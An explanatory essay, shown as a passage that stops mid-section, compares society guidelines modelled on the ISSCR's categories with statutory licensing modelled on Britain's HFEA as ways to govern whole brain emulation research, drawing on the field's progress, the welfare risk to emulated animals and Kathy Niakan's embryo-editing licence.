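# Who Should Control Permission for Brain Emulation Research: Scientific Societies or a Licensing Authority?

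## Brain emulation and the idea of a review gate

A whole brain emulation is a computer model meant to match the internal causal workings of a whole brain at a chosen level of detail. A successful emulation would do what the original brain would do, and for the same reasons. Nobody has succeeded yet, even for a worm, but neuroscientists now have complete wiring maps of a few small nervous systems and are already running models based on them.

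Some philosophers think that a good enough emulation of an animal could suffer. If they are right, some experiments on emulations should perhaps require permission beforehand. A scientific society could grant or refuse it under rules it writes for its own field, or a legislature could set up a public authority to do so and make it a crime to work without a licence. Stem cell and embryo research has been governed in both ways, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence. How well either arrangement would carry over to emulation depends on who does the research, what equipment they use, and how close they have come to creating anything that might feel.

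### Emulation and simulation

"Brain simulation" is a broader term than "brain emulation". It covers any computer model of neural activity, including partial or simplified models that copy no particular brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal dynamics, so a model that merely reproduces the outputs is a simulation, however convincing. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

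A brain model's size does not determine whether it is an emulation. In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, worked with Japanese colleagues to run a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives its size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. The team assembled the model from databases of cell types and connections, without a complete wiring map of a single mouse. A fly model with 140,000 neurons that follows the wiring of an actual fly is therefore closer to an emulation.

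Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, summarised on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. A model that meets the standard is only a candidate, since it could still make poor predictions about the animal. The definition of "whole brain" is also unsettled. One version of the report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Scientists can work with that discrepancy, but a regulation that relied on the term would have to specify a number.

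### How researchers build one

Work on an individual animal starts with recording, because the mapping that follows destroys the brain. Researchers monitor neurons in the living animal with electrodes or with fluorescent markers that light up with activity. The recordings show how neurons behave, which cannot be learned from wiring alone. By Zanichelli and colleagues' count, nobody has individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in a larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons in a worm.

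The next step is the connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes, a slow job called proofreading.

The last stage is to build and run the model. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes the simplest method, which the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues applied to the fruit fly in 2024. The connectome becomes a table of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses that neuron *j* makes onto neuron *i*, and can carry a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. Each model neuron adds up its inputs until they cross a threshold, then fires. All neurons have the same settings,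 and each connection's strength is its table entry times a single constant, which the team found by trial and error.

This is crude, but the fly models predict how feeding and grooming circuits respond. Mineault notes that a connectome lacks the true strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from the literature or fit them to recordings. Some teams then connect the model to a simulated body to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

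### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues review five species. The table gives their figures, with newer results for the fly and the mouse.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | crawling and simple sensing in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | holding position in moving water by sight |
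| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes | whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex; the Fugaku simulation |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | feasibility runs with simplified neurons |

The worm *C. elegans* shows why a map of a brain's wiring should not be taken as a sign that emulation is near. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, yet *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) says researchers have only recently begun to simulate its whole brain, imperfectly and for a few behaviours. The Carboncopies Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that promotes emulation, goes further and states that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for brains with a few hundred neurons.

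Mapping has moved faster. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made by Google Research with the Janelia campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and other partners. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons of any map so far. It also includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a modeller can follow signals from the senses to the nerves that drive the body.

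Mapping a mouse brain is a far larger task. The brain is about 500 times the size of the cubic millimetre that scientists have mapped, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the result $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI tracing has brought proofreading costs down to about the level of imaging costs, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre.

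The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades.

### The welfare worry

Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a background in computational neuroscience, raised the problem in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), when brain emulation was much less advanced. He argued that an emulation copies the functional structure of a brain, so if an animal's pain depends on that structure, the copy may have the pain too. Researchers will emulate animals well before people, and some hope to use the emulations in place of laboratory animals. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it may be just as cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

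Since nobody can check, Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy and suggested using virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

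Because digital brains can be copied, the stakes are higher than with live animals. The Allen Institute counts the chance to run "countless virtual experiments" among the main benefits of a digital brain. If the digital brain can suffer, each of those experiments can hurt it, at almost no cost to the experimenter. Emulation also would not spare real animals at first. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports Sandberg's point that making accurate virtual animals will probably require tests on living ones.

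The principle gives an emulation only the protection that its original has. In Britain, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) must have a licence. By strict analogy with British law, an emulated mouse would need permission but an emulated fly would not. The vertebrate closest to emulation is the zebrafish, so on the Allen Institute's estimate a gate of this kind might have its first case in three to eight years. People who think that insects feel pain will want review to start sooner, with emulated insects.

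Experts disagree about whether software can be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Some hold that a mind depends only on how a system is organised, so a faithful emulation would feel what the animal feels. Others hold that a mind requires living tissue, so no program would feel anything. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes the possibility of conscious emulations seriously and asks how vulnerable they would be. Sandberg doubts that argument alone will settle the question, and expects relevant evidence only when someone can ask a human emulation whether it is in pain. There is less dispute about today's models. Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, although some people who watched them online in September 2026 were uneasy.

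A body that controls permission would therefore have to decide without knowing. Choosing that body early has some advantage. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* observes that people have no incentive yet to discount the interests of emulations, because useful ones are not imminent. That will change once laboratories and investors have something to lose. Some would reply, though, that it is too soon for any review gate.

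### Gates, guidelines and licences

A review gate is a point in a line of research that a project may not pass without approval from a designated body. The gate could come before a team scans a brain, before it runs the resulting model, or only before it exposes the model to something painful.

Society guidelines are rules that a scientific society writes and that local committees, funders and journals apply. They have no legal force of their own. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), for example, has guidelines that sort research into permitted, specially reviewed and prohibited work.

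Statutory licensing makes an activity a crime unless a public authority has licensed it. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues such licences for research on human embryos.

No body appears to control permission for emulation itself. In Britain, a laboratory needs an animal licence to record from a living mouse, but the licensing rules do not cover the model it builds afterwards. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics out of their report. Carboncopies was still developing an ethics framework in December 2025, covering matters such as researchers' responsibilities and patients' consent, but a framework would not by itself let anyone refuse permission. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists the creation of artificial sentience as a concern in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, and knows of nobody working full time on whether emulation should go ahead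 faster.

### Three settings

Any review gate would have to work in universities, companies and open-source communities, which differ greatly in how research can be controlled.

Researchers at universities and research institutes depend on funders, employers and journals, each of which can say no. A company can do without grants and need not publish. Eon Systems, which has put a fly-brain model into a virtual body, is the best-known example. Zanichelli and colleagues think that startups and other specialised organisations may suit the next phase of the work better than academic laboratories do, so companies' share of the research may well grow.

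Open-source communities are people, often unpaid and in many countries, who build on publicly released code and data. One of them, OpenWorm, has been modelling the roundworm since 2011. The male fly map, which Janelia offers free with its tools to researchers worldwide, shows how quickly others can join in. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology article, the map took ten years to make, including 44 person-years of proofreading. Two days after its publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was using it to steer a fly in Minecraft with the help of an AI model. Mineault cautions that most demonstrations of this sort lack a genuine loop from sensation to movement. Still, no committee, funder or journal had to approve this one. Smith is also a university student, so the open-source and university settings overlap.

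### Four questions for any gate

Whoever runs a gate, it is credible only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the body learn of the project?
2. Can it judge the project?
3. Does its refusal stop the work?
4. Do people outside the field accept its judgement?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a society could very nearly keep a list of them. But projects could become harder to detect. One graphics processor can already run a nervous system the size of an insect's. A mouse-scale model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest current chip holds 288 gigabytes, so four to seven chips could store it, though linking them fast enough would be harder. Missing data now limit mouse emulation more than hardware does, and once a map of the mouse brain is public, a small team could work on an emulation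 without anyone noticing.

To judge a project, reviewers must decide whether the model is an emulation, how faithful it is, and whether the planned experiment could hurt it. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating models, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Even a panel of the best specialists would have to guess whether a model is sentient, though it would guess better than a panel without them.

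Whether a refusal stops the work depends on how it is enforced. A funder can withhold money and a journal can turn down a paper, while a court can punish. Refusals are harder to enforce for emulation than for embryo research because the controlled material is a file. A team that is refused permission can send the file to someone in another country who never applied.

The small number of specialists makes it harder for people outside the field to accept a panel's decisions. Any competent reviewer is likely to know the applicant and may have a financial stake in the outcome. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report with four others, holds equity in Eon Systems. The report's website discloses this, and there is nothing improper in it, but a critic of the field would ask who is left to judge independently. Adding lawyers, animal-welfare specialists and members of the public to the panel would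 address this concern, though the panel would understand the models it reviews somewhat less well.

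## The case for guidelines written by a scientific society

Stem cell research has used mixed panels of this kind for about twenty years. The ISSCR recommended them in its 2006 guidelines, which it has revised several times since. The society leaves reviewing experiments to local committees. Neuroscientists could use these guidelines as a detailed model for brain emulation.

### The five categories

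The current rules for laboratory work are in the ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), a chapter of its guidelines. The society sorts experiments into five groups by how much scrutiny they need.

Category 1A work, such as turning an established line of stem cells into muscle cells in a dish, is exempt from specialised review, in which a committee with relevant expertise assesses a project's science and ethics in addition to ordinary institutional approval. The laboratory's usual committees still check that the project belongs in this category.

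Researchers must report Category 1B work to the specialised committee, which normally lets them proceed. This category includes making human eggs or sperm from stem cells, provided that nobody tries to fertilise them. The society wants these reports partly because they help committees spot work that may need full review later.

Category 2 research needs approval from a specialised committee before it can begin. The category includes growing a human embryo in the laboratory for up to 14 days or until the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis) appears, whichever comes first. The society stopped prohibiting growth past 14 days outright in 2021, but such work would also need broad public support and permission under local law. Category 2 also includes embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate part of early embryo development. The Progress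 Educational Trust (2025), a British charity, notes that only some of these models needed specialised review before August 2025, but now all three-dimensional ones do.

Category 3A covers research the society does not currently permit because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical questions. Transferring a gene-edited embryo to a uterus is an example. The ISSCR accepts that there may be good reasons to do this one day, for instance if correcting a harmful gene were a couple's only way to have a genetically related child.

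Category 3B of the ISSCR's guidelines covers research that the society prohibits because it thinks most people regard it as unethical or scientifically pointless. The category includes transferring an embryo model to the uterus of a living woman or animal. In 2025 the society added a ban on growing one in an artificial system to the point where it could survive.

### What a committee asks

The ISSCR allows a committee to serve one institution, a region or a whole country, and it names Britain's HFEA among the bodies well placed to do the job. A statutory authority can therefore apply a society's categories, so the two options are not mutually exclusive.

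The committee must include scientists or doctors who know the field, ethicists, people familiar with local law, and community members who do not work for the institution. Some of the scientists must have no part in the project. All members must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest so that the committee can remove or reduce those conflicts.

The committee first asks whether the science is sound, whether the project needs the materials it would use, and whether the researchers are competent. A team that wants to work with human embryos, for example, should already have cultured animal embryos. The committee then turns to ethics and asks whether another method could give the answer, why the team would use human material when an animal model might do, and how many embryos it needs. If the project involves an embryo model, the committee also asks why a simpler model would not be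 enough and when the experiment will end.

Approval for an embryo model comes in stages. The team proposes a time limit tied to stages of development and reports regularly as the work proceeds. It can ask for more time only if it has kept the committee informed, and the ISSCR rules out open-ended approval. The reason for working in stages is clearest in research on chimeras (here, animal embryos that contain human cells). The human cells may spread in unexpected ways, so researchers have to stop and check at set points before continuing.

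Staged approval would suit emulation because reviewers would know even less about what to expect. A committee could approve ten simulated minutes of a zebrafish's life, study the recordings and then decide whether to allow an hour.

The ISSCR also asks scientists who work on embryo models to state the relevant category in their research proposals and publications, including preprints (papers posted before peer review). They should also show that the lead researcher understands the law where the work takes place. Funders and editors can then question how a team has classified its work. The society depends on funders, editors and employers to uphold its rules.

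### The exemption for neural organoids

The ISSCR has already had to decide how to oversee nervous tissue that might one day feel something. Neural organoids are small three-dimensional cultures of brain cells, grown from stem cells to model part of a brain. The society puts them in Category 1A because it sees "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain in them that would justify specialised review. It adds that researchers should watch for ethical problems as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. This passage dates from 2021, and the revisions in the ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) concern only embryo models.

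Stricter conditions apply when researchers put human nerve cells into the nervous system of an animal that has already been born. This work does not need specialised review either, but the committee that oversees animal research must include someone who knows stem cell or developmental biology. The team first records what is normal for the species, then runs a small pilot study and watches the altered animals for changes in their welfare. It keeps reporting to the committee, which can alter the experiment or withdraw animals from it. An emulation team could follow a similar routine, since it needs recordings from the living animal anyway.

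Many people who work on organoids are less comfortable with the present arrangements. In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee the research. According to the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), they accepted that nobody yet knows whether organoids could become sentient, and they wanted someone to monitor the field continuously. The report also says that professional societies update their guidelines too slowly.

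The ISSCR requires review only once there is evidence that organoid tissue feels something. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, review would be required without that evidence. The ISSCR's approach is reasonable for organoids, since an organoid does not copy any animal's brain and a committee would have little to look for.

This approach would work badly for emulation. If Sandberg is right that such evidence will come only with human emulations, a rule that applied only once the evidence existed would not cover any of the animal experiments. A society that wrote rules for emulation would have to exempt projects on some other ground, such as the size of the model or the species it copies.

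### Why defenders prefer a society

The ISSCR (2025) called its guidelines "the international benchmark" for rigour in stem cell research when it announced the 2025 update. The society has nearly 5,000 members in more than 80 countries, and international reach is probably the greatest strength of its approach. A statute applies only in the country that passed it, but a scientist in a country with no law on embryo models can still follow the guidelines. The ISSCR says they also help such countries develop their own regulation. It argues that common standards allow scientists in one country to accept work from another as valid.

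Brain emulation is at least as international. American and Japanese researchers built the Fugaku mouse simulation together, and Carboncopies alone has nearly 100 team members across North America, Europe and beyond. However, people in any country can ignore guidelines.

Defenders also point to scientists' expertise. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Janet Rossant of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto led the 2025 update. In it, the society dropped the distinction between "integrated" and "non-integrated" embryo models, which had determined which models needed specialised review. Few legislators would have known about this distinction, let alone that it should be dropped.

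Whoever writes rules for emulation must decide technical questions that are no easier, such as whether a model that gives every neuron the same settings could be faithful enough to matter. Rules written without the few people who work on emulation would probably be bad. But those people also have the most to gain from lenient rules, and putting outsiders on a committee cannot fully correct for that, because the outsiders apply categories that the field has largely drawn up.

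A society can also set different levels of oversight. Category 1B requires little more than an email from a researcher, and it keeps the committee informed about what work is under way. The society can ask people to report that they are emulating a fly without first settling whether flies feel pain. Category 3A lets a society refuse an experiment for now without declaring it wrong for ever. A legislature could create levels too, but a duty to report is more serious when failing to report is a crime.

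Guidelines from a scientific society may also encourage cooperation. The ISSCR urges scientists to talk to their committee while they are still designing an experiment. A researcher with a doubtful case will probably find it easier to ask colleagues for advice than to approach an authority that can prosecute. At Asilomar, the scientists said they wanted practical, up-to-date guidance on difficult questions.

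Cooperation matters more in emulation than in embryo research, because an emulation project is easier to hide. But a researcher with private money can decline to cooperate.

### An illustration for emulation

No society has drawn up categories for emulation. The table is an illustration that combines the ISSCR's five groups with Sandberg's principle of analogy.

| Category | Sample projects (illustration only) |
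|---|---|
| 1A: exempt | Proofreading a fly's wiring map; running a roundworm model in a virtual body; simulating a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex |
| 1B: reportable | Connecting a whole-brain fly model to a virtual body; running a model of the whole mouse cortex built from databases |
| 2: specialised review | The first run of a zebrafish model that meets the minimum standard for an emulation; simulating an injury in a fly emulation; running a mouse emulation with its pain system removed |
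| 3A: not permitted at present | Testing painkillers on thousands of copies of a mouse emulation; emulating a monkey's whole brain; releasing a working mouse emulation for anyone to use |
| 3B: prohibited | Emulating a person who did not consent; hurting an emulated vertebrate for entertainment |

Some of these placements are easier to defend than others. The mouse cortex model is a simulation rather than an emulation, but a committee might reasonably want to know about one that large. By strict analogy with British law, injuring an emulated fly would be exempt, but it is in Category 2 as a concession to people who think insects feel pain.

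Painkiller research is the hardest case because it might spare living mice but hurt many emulated ones. Category 3A seems right while nobody can tell whether emulated mice feel pain, since it is meant for work that may turn out to be justified. Someone who thinks software almost certainly feels nothing would move the project to Category 2, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

The bottom row has weaker support than it appears to. The ISSCR bases its prohibitions on broad international consensus, which could not exist yet for emulation because few people outside the field have thought about it.

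The ISSCR's categories for embryo research depend mainly on what researchers make, how far they let it develop and where they put it. With an emulation, what researchers do to the model matters just as much, which would affect every row. They could let a fly emulation groom itself in one experiment and give it a simulated burn in the next. A committee would therefore have to approve each experiment as well as the model, including the stimuli, the number of copies and the length of the run. The ISSCR tells researchers to use the minimum number of embryos, and an emulation society could ask for the minimum number of runs.

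Projects could instead be sorted by how the system behaves, as Wolfson (2026) proposes for AI in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*. A system that shows no sign of inner experience gets the same protection as equipment. One that shows distress, expresses preferences or refers to itself gets graduated protection, and one that researchers know or strongly presume to be conscious gets full moral consideration. If signs appear during an experiment, researchers must suspend it and reassess the system. Wolfson relies on behaviour because ethics committees often lack the expertise to judge whether a system's internal design satisfies a theory of consciousness.

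The rule about suspension would be worth including in any emulation guidelines, but behaviour is a poor basis for the categories. A faithful fly emulation in a virtual body will recoil from threats because flies do, so it would leave the bottom tier immediately, however little it felt. Without a body, the same emulation could not recoil, so it would count as equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include the body.

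### Texts that already exist

A society would not have to start from a blank page. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, offer five principles for organisations whose work might produce conscious AI, whether or not they intend it to:

1. Research should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious systems and to understand the benefits and risks of consciousness in AI.
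2. Organisations should develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims and they have effective ways to minimise suffering.
3. They should advance gradually, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
4. They should share what they learn, but keep it from people who might use it to build conscious systems and mistreat them.
5. They should not make overconfident or misleading claims about conscious AI.

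Some of the accompanying advice would apply directly to emulation. Butlin and Lappas suggest running fewer copies of a system for less time, checking for signs of consciousness at several stages, and having independent experts audit the checks. They also recommend borrowing the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine procedures so that they hurt less. They say an organisation that believes it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause its work.

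The second principle is strict enough to rule out some drug research. Suppose a laboratory wants to emulate a mouse to test drugs and expects the emulated mouse to be conscious. Under this principle, it should not proceed unless the work would also contribute significantly to protecting or understanding conscious systems.

The fourth principle would be awkward for neuroscientists, who are used to sharing their work. Janelia makes its fly map freely available, but a team that believed its mouse emulation was conscious would have to keep the full technical details from most colleagues.

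These principles are commitments that an organisation makes about its own conduct. It consults outsiders but decides for itself whether to proceed, and no committee can refuse permission. Butlin and Lappas admit that their measures may fail where the incentives to behave badly are strong, and they expect that legislation will probably be needed. Their independence is also open to question, since Conscium, a London company with which Lappas is affiliated, funded Butlin's work on the paper. PRISM, an organisation concerned with the prospect of conscious machines, has taken up the principles. Its *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* invites supporters to sign an open letter on Conscium's website.

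The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* is about emulation itself. Carboncopies began the project partly because it had seen people address the ethics of AI only after the technology was in use. The outline has four themes: whether an emulation of a person is still that person, whether emulations have moral status, who gets access to the technology, and how to provide safety and oversight. Much of this concerns future human patients. A committee would first have to decide what researchers may do to an emulated fish, which the outline covers only under the general heading of moral status. The outline has no categories of experiment and no committee to approve them, although Carboncopies calls the framework a living document and invites comments.

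Carboncopies exists to promote emulation, so it is not a neutral author, but it has criticised its own field. When enthusiasts described Eon Systems' virtual fly as an "upload" in March 2026, the Carboncopies Foundation responded with *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026), which called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

Brain modellers have also worked alongside ethicists before. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme, ran from 2013 to 2023 (*The coming decade of digital brain research*) and had an ethics and society team from the start. *Beyond Research Ethics* puts the team's funding at about 3% of the overall budget, and lists among its concerns the possibility of a brain simulation becoming a person. However, the team had no role in governing the rest of the field.

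### Who would write the rules?

Computational neuroscience has no counterpart to the ISSCR, which is a serious objection to having a scientific society write the guidelines. The most obvious candidate is the Organization for Computational Neurosciences (OCNS), whose members build models of nervous systems. Volunteers created it in 2003 to run an annual meeting. It became a membership body in 2011, with a mission to represent the field, but the activities listed in its *Mission and History* are still mainly meetings and courses. Its *Code of Conduct* is about treating other people with respect.

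The Society for Neuroscience is better known and publishes journals, which would give it some leverage. Its *Professional Conduct* page lists an ethics policy, guidelines on scientific communication, a code of conduct for events and a commitment to scientific integrity. The society could add guidelines on emulation, but the list includes no scheme for sorting experiments.

The International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility (INCF) has the most suitable procedure for emulation guidelines. Its *Standards and best practices* explains that the INCF endorses technical standards that make neuroscience data easier to share and reuse. Anyone in the community can nominate a standard. A committee reviews it against published criteria, the community has 60 days to discuss it, and the committee then votes. The guidelines could go through the same steps, but the criteria would have to change, because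 they require a standard to have supporting software and users outside the group that created it.

Knowledge of consciousness is concentrated in a different society, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC). Founded in 1994, it includes neuroscientists, philosophers, doctors and others, and holds an annual conference (ASSC, *About Us*). Like the OCNS's code, the ASSC's *Code of Conduct* (2024) deals with personal behaviour.

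The association would also struggle to agree on what to permit. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on its first executive board, has called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so, a proposal that Butlin and Lappas reject. Other specialists doubt that the science is ready to offer guidance. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* (2026) quotes Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, as saying that scientific claims must be especially rigorous if they are to influence debates about animal welfare or AI ethics.

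Several of these bodies could do the job together, though none could do it alone. Other bodies are already trying this for neural organoids. Montojo (2026), in *From Principles to Practice*, describes discussing organoid governance at Asilomar with representatives of the ISSCR and the Society for Neuroscience. The British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) reports that the association's Council has endorsed a position statement on organoids, so a neuroscience society can take a formal view on this kind of question.

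The British association has since joined the regulators of human tissue and animal experiments, among others, in an alliance to draft guidance, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) announced in October. The alliance expects to work out what sentience means for organoids, and will consider work that combines them with computational technologies. The council's *NCOB Neural organoids Report Recommendations* also asks universities and companies to log every organoid project with their research governance staff. That is close to the ISSCR's Category 1B, and institutions could log emulation projects in the same way.

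An emulation coalition could bring together the OCNS for its modellers, the ASSC for its knowledge of consciousness, the INCF for its procedure and the Society for Neuroscience for its journals. The OCNS and the INCF already have a link, since INCF's *OCNS* page names the OCNS representative. Lawyers and animal-welfare specialists would have to come from outside these groups.

Time and money are the main obstacles. The Dana Foundation's plan for organoids would take two to three years to produce working guidelines and other resources, and its report warns that the effort will fade without committed funding. The Allen Institute estimates that a full zebrafish emulation could arrive as early as 2029. A coalition that wanted guidelines in place by then would have to start work by about the beginning of 2027. It would also lack the patients and families who gave the organoid meeting much of its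 urgency.

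## The case for licences required by law

A coalition of societies could write sensible rules for emulation and still have no way to stop a company that ignored them. The main reason to want a statute is that it binds people regardless of who funds their work. Britain has regulated research on human embryos by statute since 1991, when the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over from a voluntary body. It licenses animal experiments under a separate system with a different design.

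### What the embryo law forbids

Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans anyone from creating or keeping a human embryo outside the body, or using one in research, without a licence. The ban applies to private laboratories as well as universities.

Parliament also barred the HFEA from licensing some acts. No licence can let anyone put a human embryo in an animal, or keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day at the latest, not counting time in storage, which is the source of Britain's 14-day rule. The HFEA also notes that transferring any embryo used in research to a woman is illegal.

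Someone who creates or uses an embryo without a licence faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum is ten years for something that no licence could allow, such as growing an embryo for three weeks. An applicant who knowingly or recklessly gives the HFEA false information can go to prison for two years. Junior staff have a defence if they followed instructions and reasonably believed that a licence covered the work.

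An emulation statute could likewise set a lower sentence for running a zebrafish emulation without first applying for a licence than for hurting an emulated mouse for entertainment, because the first is a lesser wrong.

### How a project gets its licence

A research project needs a purpose that Parliament has approved. The list covers:

- understanding or treating serious disease
- learning the causes of congenital conditions
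- learning the causes of miscarriage
- improving infertility treatment
- improving contraception
- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
- increasing knowledge about how embryos develop

Ministers can add purposes by regulation. The last item on the list is so broad that almost any serious study of embryos would qualify.

The harder requirement is that the project must need to use embryos. The HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) calls this the "necessity test", and the authority may not grant a licence until it is satisfied that the project meets it. A scientist who could get the answer from mice or stem cells should fail the test.

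Each research licence covers one project, for up to three years, on specified premises. It names one individual, the "person responsible", who supervises the work and is legally required to ensure that staff are suitable, equipment is proper and everyone follows the licence conditions. The HFEA must be satisfied with that person's qualifications, experience and character. Its inspectors must visit licensed premises at least once every two years, according to the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023).

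If the authority intends to refuse an application, it must first tell the applicant why. The applicant then has 28 days to ask for a chance to respond, in writing or in person. After a refusal, the applicant has another 28 days to demand that an appeals committee reconsider the application from scratch. The Progress Educational Trust reported that this committee had seven members when the HFEA set it up, none of whom sat on the authority. An applicant who loses there can go to the High Court (the Court of Session in Scotland), but only on a point of law.

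The HFEA can later add conditions to a licence, suspend it for up to three months at a time, or revoke it. But in *Regina (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre and another)* (2013), the High Court ruled that a new condition could not take effect until the licence holder had finished appealing. A suspension stays in force while the holder challenges it, so the HFEA can stop all of a centre's work immediately but may have to wait months to restrict part of it.

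### Kathy Niakan's application

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked to edit the genes of human embryos. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application* describes this as the first such request in Britain. Niakan wanted to disable particular genes, starting with one called OCT4, and see how embryos developed without them.

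The minutes and inspection report in the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) show that the HFEA renewed a licence. It had first licensed the project in 2005, and Niakan was asking to add gene editing to it. News reports such as Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) treated the renewal as a new licence.

Two inspectors visited on 20 October 2015 and checked the laboratory's records, consent procedures and storage. They reported that over three years the project had received 736 donated embryos, thawed 367 and found 118 good enough to use. They also noticed that an incubator in a room shared with other groups had no lock, and Niakan promised not to use it until it had one.

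Two expert reviewers, unnamed in the minutes, then questioned the plan. The first could not support it because they doubted that Niakan would get enough normal embryos at the right stage. The second asked whether the design kept the number of embryos down. One reviewer also suggested silencing the genes without editing them. Niakan answered both in writing.

Four committee members met on 14 January 2016 with a legal adviser. Andy Greenfield, a geneticist, chaired the meeting, and the deputy chair, Lee Rayfield, was a bishop. The committee found human embryos necessary because the team wanted to study genes that are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage, and because stem cells cannot reproduce everything an embryo does. It thought gene editing was a justified method. It also decided that doubts about the supply of embryos were no reason to refuse a licence, because Niakan's plan estimated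 the number of embryos for each step and made each step depend on the results of the one before.

Ethics approval caused the main difficulty. The local research ethics committee had told Niakan to wait for the HFEA's decision, while the HFEA expected ethics approval to come first. In his answer to Robert Flello's *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department of Health*, the minister George Freeman confirmed that the law does not set the order, but said that under HFEA guidance, ethics approval was expected before a licence. The HFEA renewed the licence for three years on condition that no gene editing began until the ethics committee had agreed and the HFEA had seen proof of its agreement.

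The HFEA announced the decision on 1 February 2016, four to five months after the application. Niakan's team published its findings on OCT4 in 2017.

Parliament had already settled how much a human embryo matters by requiring a licence for every use of one. The committee's four members, who had no special authority on moral questions, could therefore concentrate on whether the experiment needed embryos. Supporters of a statute for emulation could hope for the same division of labour, with Parliament deciding which emulations to treat as if they could suffer and a committee then judging the science.

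### The three animal licences

Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, the Home Office issues three kinds of licence. The laboratory needs an establishment licence, the programme of work needs a project licence, and each person who carries out procedures needs a personal licence for particular techniques and kinds of animal.

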